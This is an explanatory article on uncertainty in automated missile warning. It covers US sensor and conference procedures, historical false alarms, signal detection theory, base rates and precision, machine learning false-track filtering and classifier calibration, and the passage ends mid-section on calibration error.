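# Uncertainty in automated threat detection and missile warning

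## How a warning system turns sensor signals into a threat report

Automated threat detection is the use of sensors and software to infer a hostile act, such as a missile launch, from physical signals like heat and radio echoes. A missile warning system connects satellites, radars, computers and command posts so that national leaders learn within minutes that a missile is in flight and where it may land. Signals are noisy, equipment fails, some harmless events resemble launches, and many launches are not attacks, so a report has only some probability of being correct. The stakes are highest with nuclear forces. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, so a government that wants the option of launch on warning (ordering retaliation on sensor evidence, before any warhead has landed) must judge the report in less time.

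Most of what the public knows about these systems comes from the United States, through released instructions, congressional inquiries and the press.

### An alarm in January 2022

At about 7:30 a.m. Korean time on 11 January 2022, North Korea test-fired a missile. *Early warning systems first suggested North Korean missile could hit US* (Lillis, Starr and Liebermann, CNN) reported that the command that guards the US against airborne threats rushed to determine whether the missile could reach the country, and briefly acted as if it could. The first telemetry readings suggested that the missile could hit as far away as the Aleutian Islands or the California coast, according to The Hill's *Early warning systems warned North Korea missile could hit US*. US and North American commands soon judged those readings wrong, and the missile fell into the sea.

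Air Force Times' *Did the military prepare to shoot down a North Korean missile* (2022) relays a timeline from the news site The War Zone. Within minutes of the launch, air traffic controllers had orders to hold aircraft on the ground for Anchorage, Seattle, Oakland and Los Angeles. Sixteen minutes later, a second advisory gave the all-clear. Both advisories reportedly came from the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the joint US-Canadian command that assesses attacks on the continent. But AVweb's *Mystery FAA Ground Stop Leads To Speculation On N. Korean Missile Test* reported that the Federal Aviation Administration called the stop a routine precaution and that NORAD denied issuing an alert. The early readings and the ground stop are therefore probably linked, but the link is disputed.

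An operator in the second minute of such a flight can know that something very hot is rising from North Korea, and roughly how fast and in which direction. The landing point is another matter, because it depends on the speed of the missile when its motor stops, and the motor may still be burning. If one ignores air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, the greatest distance that a freely coasting missile can cover is

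R = v² / g

where v is the speed at burnout and g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. A burnout speed of 2.6 kilometres per second gives about 700 kilometres, which is the distance that Japan's defence ministry reported for the January missile. Twice the speed gives four times the distance, and an error of 10% in the estimated speed becomes an error of about 20% in the range. The formula also assumes that the missile coasts. The Hill's report described this one as similar to a hypersonic glide weapon, which can turn and glide after burnout, and then a projection from the early track loses much of its basis. (This is textbook reasoning. It does not reconstruct what NORAD's computers did that day.)

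Nor can any sensor measure what the North Korean leadership meant by the launch.

### Detection, discrimination, notification

US Strategic Command, which is responsible for American nuclear forces, described how sensor signals become threat reports in a September 2011 instruction, SI 534-16. The Nautilus Institute, a research organisation, obtained a redacted copy in 2018 under the Freedom of Information Act. The institute's director, Hayes (2026), comments on it in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (NUDET stands for nuclear detonation). He cautions that newer rules may have replaced the instruction, but thinks the main design still holds.

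The instruction divides warning into three roles. Detection means picking out a real event, such as a missile launch, from background noise and known satellites in orbit. If noise resembles a launch closely enough, the sensor system or its operator may release a notification. Next, in discrimination, analysts use characteristics such as location and azimuth (the compass direction of flight) to separate events that threaten US interests from those that do not. Notification means sending the result to command centres, by computer or by voice, with the who, what, when and where needed for a decision.

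The first two roles both involve classification, which here means assigning a signal to a category such as missile or aircraft. An operator classifies when he decides that a hot spot is a rocket motor, and again when he decides which type of rocket it is.

In January 2022, sensors detected a North Korean missile launch, but at the discrimination stage the first readings wrongly indicated that the missile could reach American territory.

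Strategic Command wrote that the relationship between the system's performance and the number of anomalous reports can be adjusted for each role, but the potential for such reports "can never be eliminated". Choosing the setting and estimating how many of the resulting alarms are correct involve thresholds and base rates. The choice differs by mission. For short-range missiles aimed at troops in a region, where flight times are brief, the instruction prioritizes speed over certainty and allows more false reports. The priority is reversed for strategic warning, which informs decisions about nuclear war.

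In the regional system, the first voice report gives the unit's call sign, whether there is a single launch or several, the nearest country of origin and, where local rules require it, the areas at risk. The format that Hayes reproduces has no place for a probability, so a commander hears the same words whether the evidence for a launch is overwhelming or marginal. Corrections follow in later calls.

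### What the sensors measure

An American warning satellite measures infrared light. The exhaust of a large rocket motor is hot gas, much of it water vapour and carbon dioxide, and it radiates strongly at wavelengths of a few thousandths of a millimetre. The same gases in the lower atmosphere absorb part of this light. This helps by dimming the glow of the ground, but it also hides the missile until it has climbed out of the thickest air. The ground station receives a record of a moving point's brightness over time, and the system compares this signature with those of missiles from earlier launches.

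A single satellite measures only the direction of a heat source, so the source could lie anywhere along one line of sight. Two satellites viewing the same plume from different angles can fix its position in three dimensions. Strategic Command's instruction requires this "stereo" coverage of an entire area before a unit may rate its infrared coverage there as fully capable. The method works only until the motor stops, after a few minutes. The bright plume then disappears, and the warhead coasts through space, giving off far less heat.

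A radar sends out a radio pulse and times the echo. The distance to the object is the speed of light multiplied by the delay and divided by two, so an object 3,000 kilometres away returns an echo after 20 thousandths of a second. The direction of the beam gives the object's angle, and the shift in frequency gives its speed towards or away from the radar. From a series of these measurements, a computer can calculate the object's path and extend it to a point of impact. Radar can detect a solid object that has no hot exhaust, but only once the object is above the radar's horizon, so radar reports later than the satellites. Echoes are also faint. Their strength falls with the fourth power of distance, so an object twice as far away returns a sixteenth of the signal.

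The harmless things that can look like a missile differ from sensor to sensor. For infrared, Strategic Command lists the aurora and solar glare as background noise, and Hayes notes that jet afterburners can register too. Space Operations Command's *Space Warning Squadrons* (2022), a directive for the units that run the American sensors, mentions that civilian agencies use the same satellites to study wildfires and geologic activity, so the data include fires and volcanoes as well as missiles. Sunlight on high clouds probably caused the Soviet alarm of September 1983.

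For radar, the objects that look like missiles are mostly in orbit. On 3 October 1979, a US radar at Mount Hebo, built to detect missiles launched from submarines, picked up a spent rocket body that was about to fall out of orbit, and the system falsely reported a launch and an impact. The mistake is understandable because an object falling from low orbit follows a path that meets the ground, as a warhead's does. Hart and Goldwater (1980), two US senators, describe the case in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. They also describe errors with no outside stimulus, in which a computer or communications link generates false data. NORAD officials estimated that this happened two or three times a year.

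The 2022 directive states that infrared satellite reports "cannot, by themselves, provide unambiguous strategic warning". The United States therefore seeks confirmation from radar, an arrangement known as dual phenomenology. Yet the same directive tasks the warning units with providing "unambiguous" information, and the word recurs throughout SI 534-16. Hayes objects that real information is normally degraded, and that designing procedures around unambiguous data is "likely often misleading if not delusional". The objection is fair for a single report, but a defender of the wording could answer that it sets a standard for the system as a whole, which combines data from several sensors with the judgment of several people.

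### Four outcomes and two questions

Any yes-or-no report about a threat has four possible outcomes.

| | The system reports a threat | The system reports no threat |
|---|---|---|
| **A threat exists** | Hit | Miss (false negative) |
| **No threat exists** | False alarm (false positive) | Correct rejection |

The detection probability is the number of hits divided by the number of real threats (hits plus misses). The false alarm rate, as a proportion, is the number of false alarms divided by the number of harmless signals. This proportion is hard to calculate for a warning satellite because there is no natural way to count the glints and warm patches that the software did not flag. Engineers often report false alarms per hour or per year instead, but these figures are not interchangeable with the proportion.

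Everything in the table depends on what counts as a threat. "Someone has launched a missile" and "we are under attack" are different claims, so the same report can be a hit for the first and a false alarm for the second. On 15 March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four submarine-launched missiles from near the Kuril Islands to train its troops. The launches were real and the sensors had not malfunctioned, but one missile produced what Hart and Goldwater called an unusual threat fan (the area in which it might land). Because it was unclear where that missile was going, the US command posts began a formal threat assessment.

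Strategic Command's categories of error cover more than the table does. For regional warning units, SI 534-16 defines a "false report" as one that describes an event that did not happen or did not meet the criteria for release, so a real launch can lead to a false report. A "mission failure" is a miss, meaning an event that met the criteria but that the operator did not release. The other two categories are mistyping, in which a unit reports a real event under the wrong category, and double release, in which one missile appears under two track numbers. A double release is neither a clean hit nor a false alarm, because it reports two missiles when there is one.

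### From a report to a conference

In 1980, duty officers at four American command posts joined a conference call when data suggested a threat or were ambiguous. Hart and Goldwater described three levels of call.

At the lowest level, the missile display conference, duty officers examined the sensor data. The call ended when the commander of NORAD judged whether there was a threat to North America. If he thought a threat was possible, the next step was a threat assessment conference, which brought in more senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Its participants could order early measures to help the forces survive. The highest level, the missile attack conference, brought in the President.

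The counts show how steeply the numbers fell from level to level:

| | 1979 | January to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine missile display conferences | 1,544 | 2,159 |
| Missile display conferences on a possible threat | 78 | 69 |
| Threat assessment conferences | 2 | 2 |
| Missile attack conferences | 0 | 0 |

A possible threat to North America came up about every five days in 1979 and every two to three days in the first half of 1980. Each of the four threat assessment conferences had a different cause: the falling rocket body, simulated data that had got into NORAD's computer, the Soviet training launch, and a faulty chip in a communications computer. Only one involved a missile in flight. No missile attack conference had ever taken place.

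Much less is public about the present arrangement. The extracts from SI 534-16 in Hayes's analysis name a "National Event" conference and a "National Threat" conference. These may correspond to the two lower levels of 1980, though Hayes cites no definition that would confirm this. Regional warning has its own conference, called First Detect First Report, in which the unit that first detects a missile reports to all users at once and a central Missile Warning Center then sorts real data from false. Hayes cites a figure of six to 20 missiles detected in an uneventful shift at the Space Force's satellite warning base in Colorado, compared with hundreds in a day during some recent wars. He knows of no public count of how many events the present system detects and dismisses.

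### Where machine learning now sits

Machine learning, software that derives its rules from examples, is now used in the data processing stage of this chain. The extent of its use is harder to establish because the most definite claims come from contractors.

The fielded system, Future Operationally Resilient Ground Evolution (FORGE), is a new ground system for the infrared satellites. Space Operations Command announced that the 11th Space Warning Squadron had accepted its second delivery on 23 September 2025, including the software for mission data processing. The command promised more accuracy and a faster cadence but did not mention artificial intelligence in the announcement. *Space Force operationally accepts SciTec Forge missile warning ground system* (Oxford, 2025) quotes an executive of the contractor, SciTec, who says that FORGE has "AI/ML throughout the stack" and that this is dramatically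 increasing the system's sensitivity. He gives no figures and does not say what happened to false alarms, which greater sensitivity tends to increase unless the software also gets better at telling launches from clutter.

The 11th, the squadron that accepted the software, has the job of trying out new applications of infrared data under Space Operations Command's 2022 directive. The directive assigns the main satellite control station to a different unit, the 2nd Space Warning Squadron, for which FORGE was then still a future requirement. So although acceptance by the 11th is good evidence that the software is in operational use, it is weak evidence that a learned model now helps to decide what reaches the President.

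At a panel in March 2025, recorded in AFA's *Missile Warning and Tracking for Next-Gen Threats* (2025), Space Force Colonel Robert Davis, who was in charge of buying warning satellites, said that machine learning work at a laboratory in Boulder would first assist the human in the processing chain and only later go deeper into the data. He guessed that the service was discarding 90% of what its sensors collect.

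The evidence is weaker for software that filters out false tracks. Lockheed Martin's *From Earth to Orbit* claims that AI goes through satellite data in seconds and helps operators tell regular activity from issues that need attention, but this is a contractor's general description and includes no error rates. Space Systems Command's *The Guardian's Edge* mentions a tool that would instantly identify the type of missile warning operators are tracking, but as an example of what mission-specific AI could include. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, expect AI to combine data from several sensors in strategic warning and so reduce false positives. They may well be right, but they infer this from official documents and from the priorities of Strategic Command, whose commander had called AI central to modernisation while insisting that humans keep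 the final say over nuclear use.

In September 2026 Military Times reported that the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, was seeking software called the Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine. The software would combine video, satellite imagery, radar and intelligence reports and issue "confidence-scored alerts" for an analyst to review or for automated use. It should produce results within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two. Bidders must show that their software detects and characterises events faster and more accurately than existing tools. Military Times mentions no requirement that the confidence scores be calibrated, which would mean that about 80% of the alerts marked 80% prove true.

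## How often an alarm is right

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, or equivalently the probability of a threat given an alarm. It can be very low even when the sensor is excellent, because it depends on the base rate (how probable a threat is before the sensor reports) as well as on the detection probability and the false alarm rate. Engineers can improve the sensor, but this does not change how common attacks are.

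### Two overlapping curves

Signal detection theory describes how to distinguish a signal from noise that resembles it. Blum and Paté-Cornell's *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2016) traces the theory's central trade-off to work by Peterson, Birdsall, Swets and others in the 1950s.

Suppose that software reduces everything a sensor has recorded about a hot spot to one number, x, which is higher the more the spot resembles a rocket plume. Harmless spots do not all give the same x, and neither do missiles. In the simplest version of the theory, the values for harmless spots form a bell curve centred on 0, and the values for missiles form a bell curve of the same width centred on d. The unit is the standard deviation, so d = 3 means that the two centres lie three standard deviations apart. The system raises an alarm whenever x exceeds a threshold t. Then

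false alarm rate = 1 − Φ(t)

detection probability = 1 − Φ(t − d)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The false alarm rate here is a proportion of harmless signals.

| Threshold t | False alarms, as a share of harmless signals | Missiles missed if d = 3 | Missiles missed if d = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 50% | 2.3% |
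| 4 | 0.003% | 84% | 15.9% |

With the curves three standard deviations apart, raising the threshold from 1 to 3 almost eliminates false alarms, but the system then misses half of the missiles. Changing the threshold always reduces one kind of error and increases the other, so reducing both requires curves that are further apart. If they are five standard deviations apart, a threshold of 3 gives the same low false alarm rate and misses only 2.3% of missiles.

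A less noisy sensor, a second viewing angle or better software can increase the separation, d, and so can repeated measurements. If a satellite measures the same spot n times and the errors are independent, averaging the measurements narrows both curves. d then grows with the square root of n, so four measurements double it. Sunlight on a cloud can reduce or remove this gain because it may bias every measurement in the same direction. Repeated measurements also take time, so a rule that puts speed first will lead to more errors.

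The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection probability against the false alarm rate for every possible threshold. It starts at the bottom left, where the threshold is so high that the system never raises an alarm, and ends at the top right, where the system always does. Guessing gives a straight diagonal between those corners, and a good sensor gives a curve that bows towards the top left. Changing the threshold moves the system along its curve, but raising the curve requires better separation between threats and harmless events.

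Analysts often summarise a ROC curve by the area under it, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen missile gives a higher reading than a randomly chosen harmless signal. For d = 3 the area is 98%, but this overstates how useful the sensor is for missile warning. Harmless signals vastly outnumber missiles, so the sensor is usable only at the far left of the curve, where the false alarm rate is very low. At a false alarm rate of 0.13%, it misses half of all missiles.

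Senators Hart and Goldwater wrote in 1980 that the satellites had to be sensitive enough to detect every launch without swamping the system with irrelevant detections. They called achieving this balance a continuing problem.

### Where to set the threshold

The best threshold depends on how common threats are and how much harm each kind of error does. Let p be the base rate of threats, and let f₁(x) and f₀(x) be the heights of the missile curve and the harmless curve at the observed reading x. The likelihood ratio, L = f₁(x) / f₀(x), is how many times more probable the reading is if the threat is real than if it is not.

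Given the reading, the probabilities of a threat and of no threat stand in the proportion p·f₁(x) to (1 − p)·f₀(x). An alarm is a mistake only if there is no threat, and then it costs C(false alarm). Silence is a mistake only if there is a threat, and then it costs C(miss). The alarm therefore has the lower expected cost when

p · f₁(x) · C(miss) > (1 − p) · f₀(x) · C(false alarm)

which rearranges to

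L > [(1 − p) / p] × [C(false alarm) / C(miss)]

The first bracket is the prior odds against a threat. The rarer the threat and the more harmful a false alarm, the stronger the evidence has to be.

Suppose that one in 100 of the hot spots a regional warning unit examines in wartime is a missile, and that sending soldiers to shelter needlessly does a thousandth as much harm as leaving them in the open under fire. With these invented numbers, the alarm is worth raising whenever the likelihood ratio L exceeds 99 × 1/1,000, or about 0.1. Even a reading that counts somewhat against a missile would therefore justify an alarm.

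A possible nuclear attack might have a base rate of one in a million. If the alarm only brings duty officers onto a conference call, a false alarm might again do a thousandth as much harm as a miss, and a likelihood ratio of about 1,000 is enough. But if the alarm could lead to a nuclear strike on a country that has not attacked, the two errors are similarly harmful and the ratio has to be about a million. The graded conferences of 1980 fit this reasoning because they let officers take low-risk steps on weak evidence and reserve drastic responses for strong evidence.

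The two policies in Strategic Command's instruction SI 534-16 are consistent with the rule, although the instruction contains no such formula. Theater commanders (those responsible for a region) call their speed-first policy "assured" warning, according to the extracts in Hayes. The name could mislead, because the policy assures only a prompt report. The procedures limit the harm from an error by requiring a unit that has released a false report to immediately send a cancellation message and reopen the voice conference to withdraw it.

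For strategic warning, the instruction allows "little room for error", which Hayes takes to mean that the system must remain nearly error-free. The same passage also requires the warning to be timely, but it does not specify how many seconds of delay are acceptable for a given reduction in false alarms. The same satellites and control station in Colorado serve both the regional and strategic missions, so the two systems start from largely the same sensor data and differ in how much evidence they require before issuing a report.

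Estimating the harm from each kind of error is harder than stating the rule. A government with missile submarines that would survive an attack loses less by missing a warning than one whose weapons are all in known silos, so the two could reasonably choose different thresholds for identical sensors. The harm from a false alarm also depends on whether leaders can reverse their response.

The rule also assumes that an alert must be issued now or not at all. In Blum and Paté-Cornell's model, an intelligence analyst can wait. She observes a new signal, updates the probabilities of the possible threats, and projects how the crisis may develop. She then weighs the drawbacks of an alert now against the value of the information she would gain by waiting, and repeats the process in the next period. An alert that arrives too late for the planned response counts as a miss, so waiting can cause the system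 to fail.

They chose not to use the optimal receiver of the 1950s because it requires the two curves to be known in advance and stay fixed, which is unrealistic for intelligence about an unfolding crisis. Satellite operators are better placed to estimate these curves, since they see harmless signals every day and test launches often. But nobody has recorded the signals of a large nuclear attack, so the curve for an attack is partly an assumption.

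### From Bayes' rule to precision

Precision follows from counting. Suppose that a system examines N cases, with detection probability D and false alarm rate F. Of these cases, p × N are threats, and the system reports D × p × N of them. The other (1 − p) × N are harmless, and the system wrongly reports F × (1 − p) × N of those. The share of alarms that are correct is therefore

precision = D·p / [D·p + F·(1 − p)]

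This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. It is often easier to use with odds:

odds of a threat after the alarm = odds before × D / F

D / F is the likelihood ratio of an alarm.

If one case in a million is a threat, a sensor that detects 99% of threats and gives a false alarm in 0.1% of harmless cases will be right in about one of every 1,000 alarms. Out of a billion cases, 1,000 are threats, and the sensor detects 990 of them. Nearly a billion are harmless, and 0.1% of these is about a million false alarms. So 990 of roughly 1,001,000 alarms are correct.

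The sensor is still useful. An alarm raises the probability of a threat from one in a million to about one in a thousand, which may well justify a closer look. Silence lowers it to about one in 100 million. But someone who hears "99% detection" may wrongly think that an alarm is 99% likely to be right.

Improving the detection probability barely raises precision. A sensor that caught every threat would still have a precision of 0.1%. Cutting false alarms tenfold would raise it to about 1%. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a million, the same as the base rate. Confirmation by a second, independent sensor would further multiply the odds that the threat is real.

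The 0.1% chance that an alarm is right is also an average over weak and strong alarms. In the bell-curve model, a sensor with these error rates has curves about 5.4 standard deviations apart and a threshold about 3.1 standard deviations above the centre of the no-missile curve. A reading just above the threshold has a likelihood ratio of only 8, so the probability of a threat is eight in a million. A reading at the centre of the missile curve has a likelihood ratio of about 2.3 million, so the probability is 70%. If the operators raised the threshold to that point, 94% of alarms would be correct, but the sensor would miss half of all real threats.

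A yes-or-no alarm hides this difference in strength, which is a good reason to pass on more than a yes or no. But the 70% and 94% figures call for caution because they depend on the far tail of the harmless curve, which contains fewer than one signal in 10 million. Real clutter may not follow a bell curve that far out, and a few odd reflections could make strong false readings many times more common than the model predicts.

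### What the satellite figures count

The most specific public figures on false alarms in missile warning come from a 2022 contest at Space Systems Command, which buys equipment for the Space Force. The command invited its staff to propose quick improvements, and the winning idea was to use machine learning to remove false missile tracks from the data of the Space-Based Infrared System (SBIRS), the main American warning satellites. Kane reported in *Three innovative ideas win fast-track funding in SSC’s inaugural Fight Tonight Competition* that personnel track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with some 1,200 false alarms for every real event.

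If 1,200 of every 1,201 tracks are false, precision is 0.083%, close to that of the imaginary sensor above. Calculating precision does not require the number of harmless signals that the software ignored, which nobody can count.

Kane described a proof of concept, with more than 100,000 false and real tracks, in which the proposed software cut false tracks by 80% without discarding a real event. Reim also reported the claim in the trade magazine Aviation Week, in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, and attributed the algorithms to the defence contractor Northrop Grumman. An 80% cut would reduce 1,200 false alarms per real event to 240, which would give a precision of 1/241, or 0.41%. The odds that a track is real would improve fivefold, but more than 99% of tracks would still be false.

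The software scores each track on dozens of features, such as motion, speed and altitude. If the claim holds, the extra features have separated the two curves further, which is better than raising a threshold. But the strength of the claim that no real event was lost depends on how many real events were in the test, and Kane does not give that number. If real tracks were as rare in the test as in operation, 100,000 tracks would include only about 83 real ones. Losing none of 83 is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true loss rate of up to 3.5%, or one missile in 28. A test with many more real tracks would be stronger evidence.

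Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is a poor guide to the risk of discarding real missiles. If the software had discarded one real missile in every 100, precision would still have been 0.41%, and a buyer who looked only at that figure would not have noticed the missed missiles.

It is also unclear whether the software would hide doubtful tracks from operators or only label them. Sodders (2023), in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*, says the aim is to present fewer false events to operators, and quotes the team's leader, Anita McCorvey, as wanting to leave them only the final decision. But John Stengel of Northrop Grumman told C4ISRNET in early 2024 that the system would flag a track that did not seem like a real missile and still present it to the operator. If the software hides doubtful tracks, an error could cause operators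 to miss a real missile. If it only labels them, an operator can still catch the error but has as many tracks to review as before.

The two operational figures do not fit easily with other public counts. If one in 1,201 of 6,500 potential events a month is real, that makes about five real events a month, or 130 in two years. In *A Changing of the Guard for Missile Warning Guardians* (Grim, 2025), the head of Space Operations Command said that the Space Force's missile warning unit had tracked thousands of missile launches and tens of thousands of infrared events in two years. Even 2,000 launches would be 15 times as many as 130. Hayes cites six to 20 missiles in an uneventful shift, which implies at least 180 a month even with only one shift a day.

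Some of the gap may reflect a real increase in missiles. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First Warning* notes that the service has faced rising numbers of missiles since January 2020, when Iran fired more than a dozen at US forces in Iraq. The unit in Grim's report also has more sensors than the SBIRS satellites. Neither seems enough to explain a factor of 15, so the counts probably refer to different things.

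The 1,200-to-1 ratio may describe raw tracks, and the 6,500 may describe events that remain after some screening. With 100 real launches a month, the ratio would imply 120,000 false tracks, or nearly three a minute, which is more than a crew could examine carefully, but 6,500 events a month is only about nine an hour. Alternatively, "real event" may have a narrow meaning, such as a launch of a particular class of missile.

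Reim describes "false missile track events" from the satellites in geosynchronous orbit, which keep pace with the Earth's rotation. This wording suggests that the events come from an early stage of processing. That stage could take place on the satellites or on the ground, since the satellites send down both events detected on board and raw data for processing on the ground (Department of Defense, 2023).

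Dividing the launches in Grim's report by the infrared events would give very roughly one in ten, but that isn't a better estimate of precision either, because the remaining events need not be errors. According to CSIS's *Space-based Infrared System (SBIRS)*, the satellites also supply data on thousands of explosions, fires, plane crashes and other non-missile events every year, and some users want that data.

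The 0.08% figure is most likely the precision of candidate tracks near the start of the chain, before people have screened out most of the false ones. It does not mean that 1,200 false warnings reach commanders for every true one. The precision of the reports that reach commanders matters more, but it is not public.

It is also uncertain whether the software entered service. Sodders put the project's budget at $5.4 million and expected operational acceptance by the second quarter of fiscal year 2025, which ended in March 2025. Reim and C4ISRNET also gave 2025. There appears to be no public confirmation that the Space Force accepted it.

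The ground system has changed since then. When Space Systems Command announced the acceptance of FORGE processing in 2025, it did not mention the false-track software or give a new ratio. Space Operations Command expects FORGE to support the older SBIRS satellites and their successors, and ExecutiveGov reports that FORGE's developers can now improve the operational system continuously. The ratio of 1,200 to 1 is therefore best treated as a figure from around 2022. Later software may have lowered it, but Stengel said that greater sensitivity brings more false tracks, so more sensitive sensors may also have raised it.

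### The conferences of 1979 and 1980

The Senate's conference counts cover a later stage of the warning process, after a detection had led officers at several command posts to confer. For the 18 months to June 1980, they total 3,703 routine display conferences, 147 conferences on possible threats and four threat assessment conferences.

If an alarm counts as correct only when North America is under attack, precision was zero at every level. That is little evidence of the system's quality, because there was no attack to detect. Calling all 3,703 routine conferences false alarms would also be misleading. Hart and Goldwater explained that officers held some of them because changes to a sensor's position or configuration might produce unusual data. They held the others after the system detected a physical event that was not a threatening or ambiguous missile launch. The senators did not give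 the proportions.

The routine count rose from about 129 a month in 1979 to 360 a month in the first half of 1980, and the senators did not explain why. The count would change if officers reconfigured the sensors more or less often, even if the sensors remained just as good at distinguishing missiles from clutter.

Possible threats made up 3.8% of all display conferences. If each of the four threat assessments followed from one of the 147 evaluations, 2.7% of evaluations led to an assessment. The duty officer convened at least one of the four, on 3 June 1980, to close the incident rather than because officers believed in an attack. Officers therefore dismissed nearly everything at an early stage, but the counts cannot show how the same officers would have handled a real attack, or whether the system missed any launches.

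### When the base rate is unknown or rising

The one-in-a-million base rate in these calculations was only an illustration. The real rate cannot be measured from history, because nobody has ever carried out a nuclear missile attack. The absence of attacks over some 65 years of missile warning is statistically compatible with any constant yearly probability from zero to about 4.5%, and there is no good reason to think that the probability has been constant.

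The conference counts at least help translate a yearly probability into a probability per case. Officers evaluated about 98 possible threats a year in 1979 and 1980. At that pace, a base rate of one in a million per evaluation corresponds to an attack about once in 10,000 years. Someone who thinks that the probability of an attack is 1% a year should use about one in 10,000. The choice matters a great deal, as the same imaginary sensor shows (99% detection, 0.1% false alarms):

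| Base rate per case | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% |
| 1 in 10 | 99% |

No single precision figure describes a sensor, because precision depends on how common real threats are (the base rate). The same report from the same sensor can be almost certainly false in calm times and almost certainly true in a grave crisis. A classifier's confidence score likewise needs correcting when the base rate differs from the one in its training data.

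Even when the base rate is unknown, one can calculate how high it must be for an alarm to be more likely right than wrong. For this sensor, the probability of an attack before the alarm must be above about one in 1,000. A commander who cannot name a base rate may still be able to judge whether the situation is that dangerous.

Another approach is to treat the base rate as uncertain and average over its possible values. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. One comes from inherent randomness, such as whether a detector gives a false alarm on a particular day, and the other from lack of knowledge, such as what the detector's false alarm rate is. Bayesian probability can handle both kinds.

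Suppose an analyst thinks base rates of one in a million and one in 1,000 are equally plausible. Their average is about one in 2,000, which makes the probability of a threat after an alarm 33%. The higher rate accounts for almost all of that average, so an analyst who only suspects that a crisis has begun should not use the peacetime base rate.

Uncertainty about the sensor has the opposite effect. If the base rate is one in 1,000 but the false alarm rate is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1%, the probability that an alarm signals a real threat falls from 50% to 15%. Research and testing can reduce this uncertainty, but the National Academies warn that better information sometimes reveals new uncertainties, and that pressure to reduce uncertainty can lead to catastrophic misinformation.

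Blum and Paté-Cornell show how a base rate might rise step by step as an analyst starts with probabilities for an adversary's intentions and capabilities and revises them with each signal. They apply the model to the days before the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, and conclude that the Japanese fleet's radio silence carried considerable information that people misread at the time. They claim only that such reasoning "may have provided valuable information". That caution is appropriate, because anyone who builds the model after the event knows which signals mattered.

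Updating also depends on which base rate is rising. More missile wars mean that a larger share of tracks are real launches, so an alarm that someone has launched a missile is more likely to be right. An alarm that the United States is under nuclear attack may not become more reliable, and could become less so if the growing number of regional launches gives officers more trajectories to misjudge.

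A crisis can change the false alarm rate as well. In peacetime, SI 534-16 requires an operator in the regional system to take two separate actions to release a missile message, which guards against accidental releases. In a crisis or war, the site commander may allow release with a single action. When missiles land within minutes, the faster warning may justify some loss of reliability. But anyone who assumes a higher base rate in a crisis and keeps the peacetime false alarm rate will trust the alarm too much.

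The cost rule has a similar complication. A higher base rate lowers the evidence needed for an alarm. At one in 1,000, the prior odds against a threat are 999 to 1, compared with about a million to 1 before. But in a crisis, a false alarm is more likely to provoke an irreversible response, which increases its expected harm and raises the threshold again. Which effect is larger depends on what the alarm triggers. The case for a lower threshold is strong for sending a crew to shelter and much weaker for a decision to launch.

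## Why a classifier's confidence score can mislead

A classifier that reports more than a yes or no usually attaches a confidence score between 0 and 1 to its answer. Operators can easily read a score of 0.99 as a 99% chance that the answer is right. The score may be close to the true probability on the data engineers used to develop the classifier, but far from it in the field.

### From raw outputs to a score

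A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose numerical settings a computer has adjusted on labelled examples. For each signal, the chain ends in one raw output, or logit, per class. Suppose that the classes are missile, aircraft and sun glint, and that the raw outputs are 4, 1 and 0. The softmax function, as Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) set it out in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, turns such numbers into positive scores that add up to 1:

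score of class k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K)]

where z_k is the raw output for class k. Here exp(4) is 54.6, exp(1) is 2.7 and exp(0) is 1, so the missile score is 54.6 / 58.3, or 0.94.

Softmax scores add up to 1 for any signal because the function divides the exponential of each raw output by the sum of the exponentials. Doubling raw outputs of 4, 1 and 0 to 8, 2 and 0 keeps the ranking the same but raises the missile score from 0.936 to 0.997. The network would make the same mistakes with either set of outputs, so at most one set of scores can match its error rate.

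Softmax scores depend only on the differences between the classifier's raw outputs. Subtracting 10 from every output leaves the scores the same, so a signal that fits every class badly can get the same score as a clear example of one class. Unless engineers add a class for unknown objects, the scores of the known classes still have to add up to 1 when the object is something new.

Training pushes the scores towards probabilities. The usual penalty for a training example is −ln(score of the correct class), which is large when the classifier is confident and wrong. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) note in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that minimising penalties of this kind guarantees calibrated scores only with unlimited data. With limited data, a flexible network can fit its examples too closely, so its scores may not be calibrated.

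### Measuring calibration

Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

where Y is the true class, Ŷ is the class with the highest score and P̂ is that score. In words, 80% of the answers with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. Few signals get precisely the same score, so analysts sort the answers into bins. The figures below are invented, for 100 tracks whose true class is known.

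| Confidence | Tracks | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 20 | 0.60 | 12 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 30 | 0.80 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 50 | 0.96 | 42 | 0.84 | 0.12 |

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence for each bin. Perfect calibration gives a diagonal line. In this example, the first point lies on the diagonal and the other two lie below it, which indicates overconfidence in those two bins.

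Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the share of tracks in each bin:

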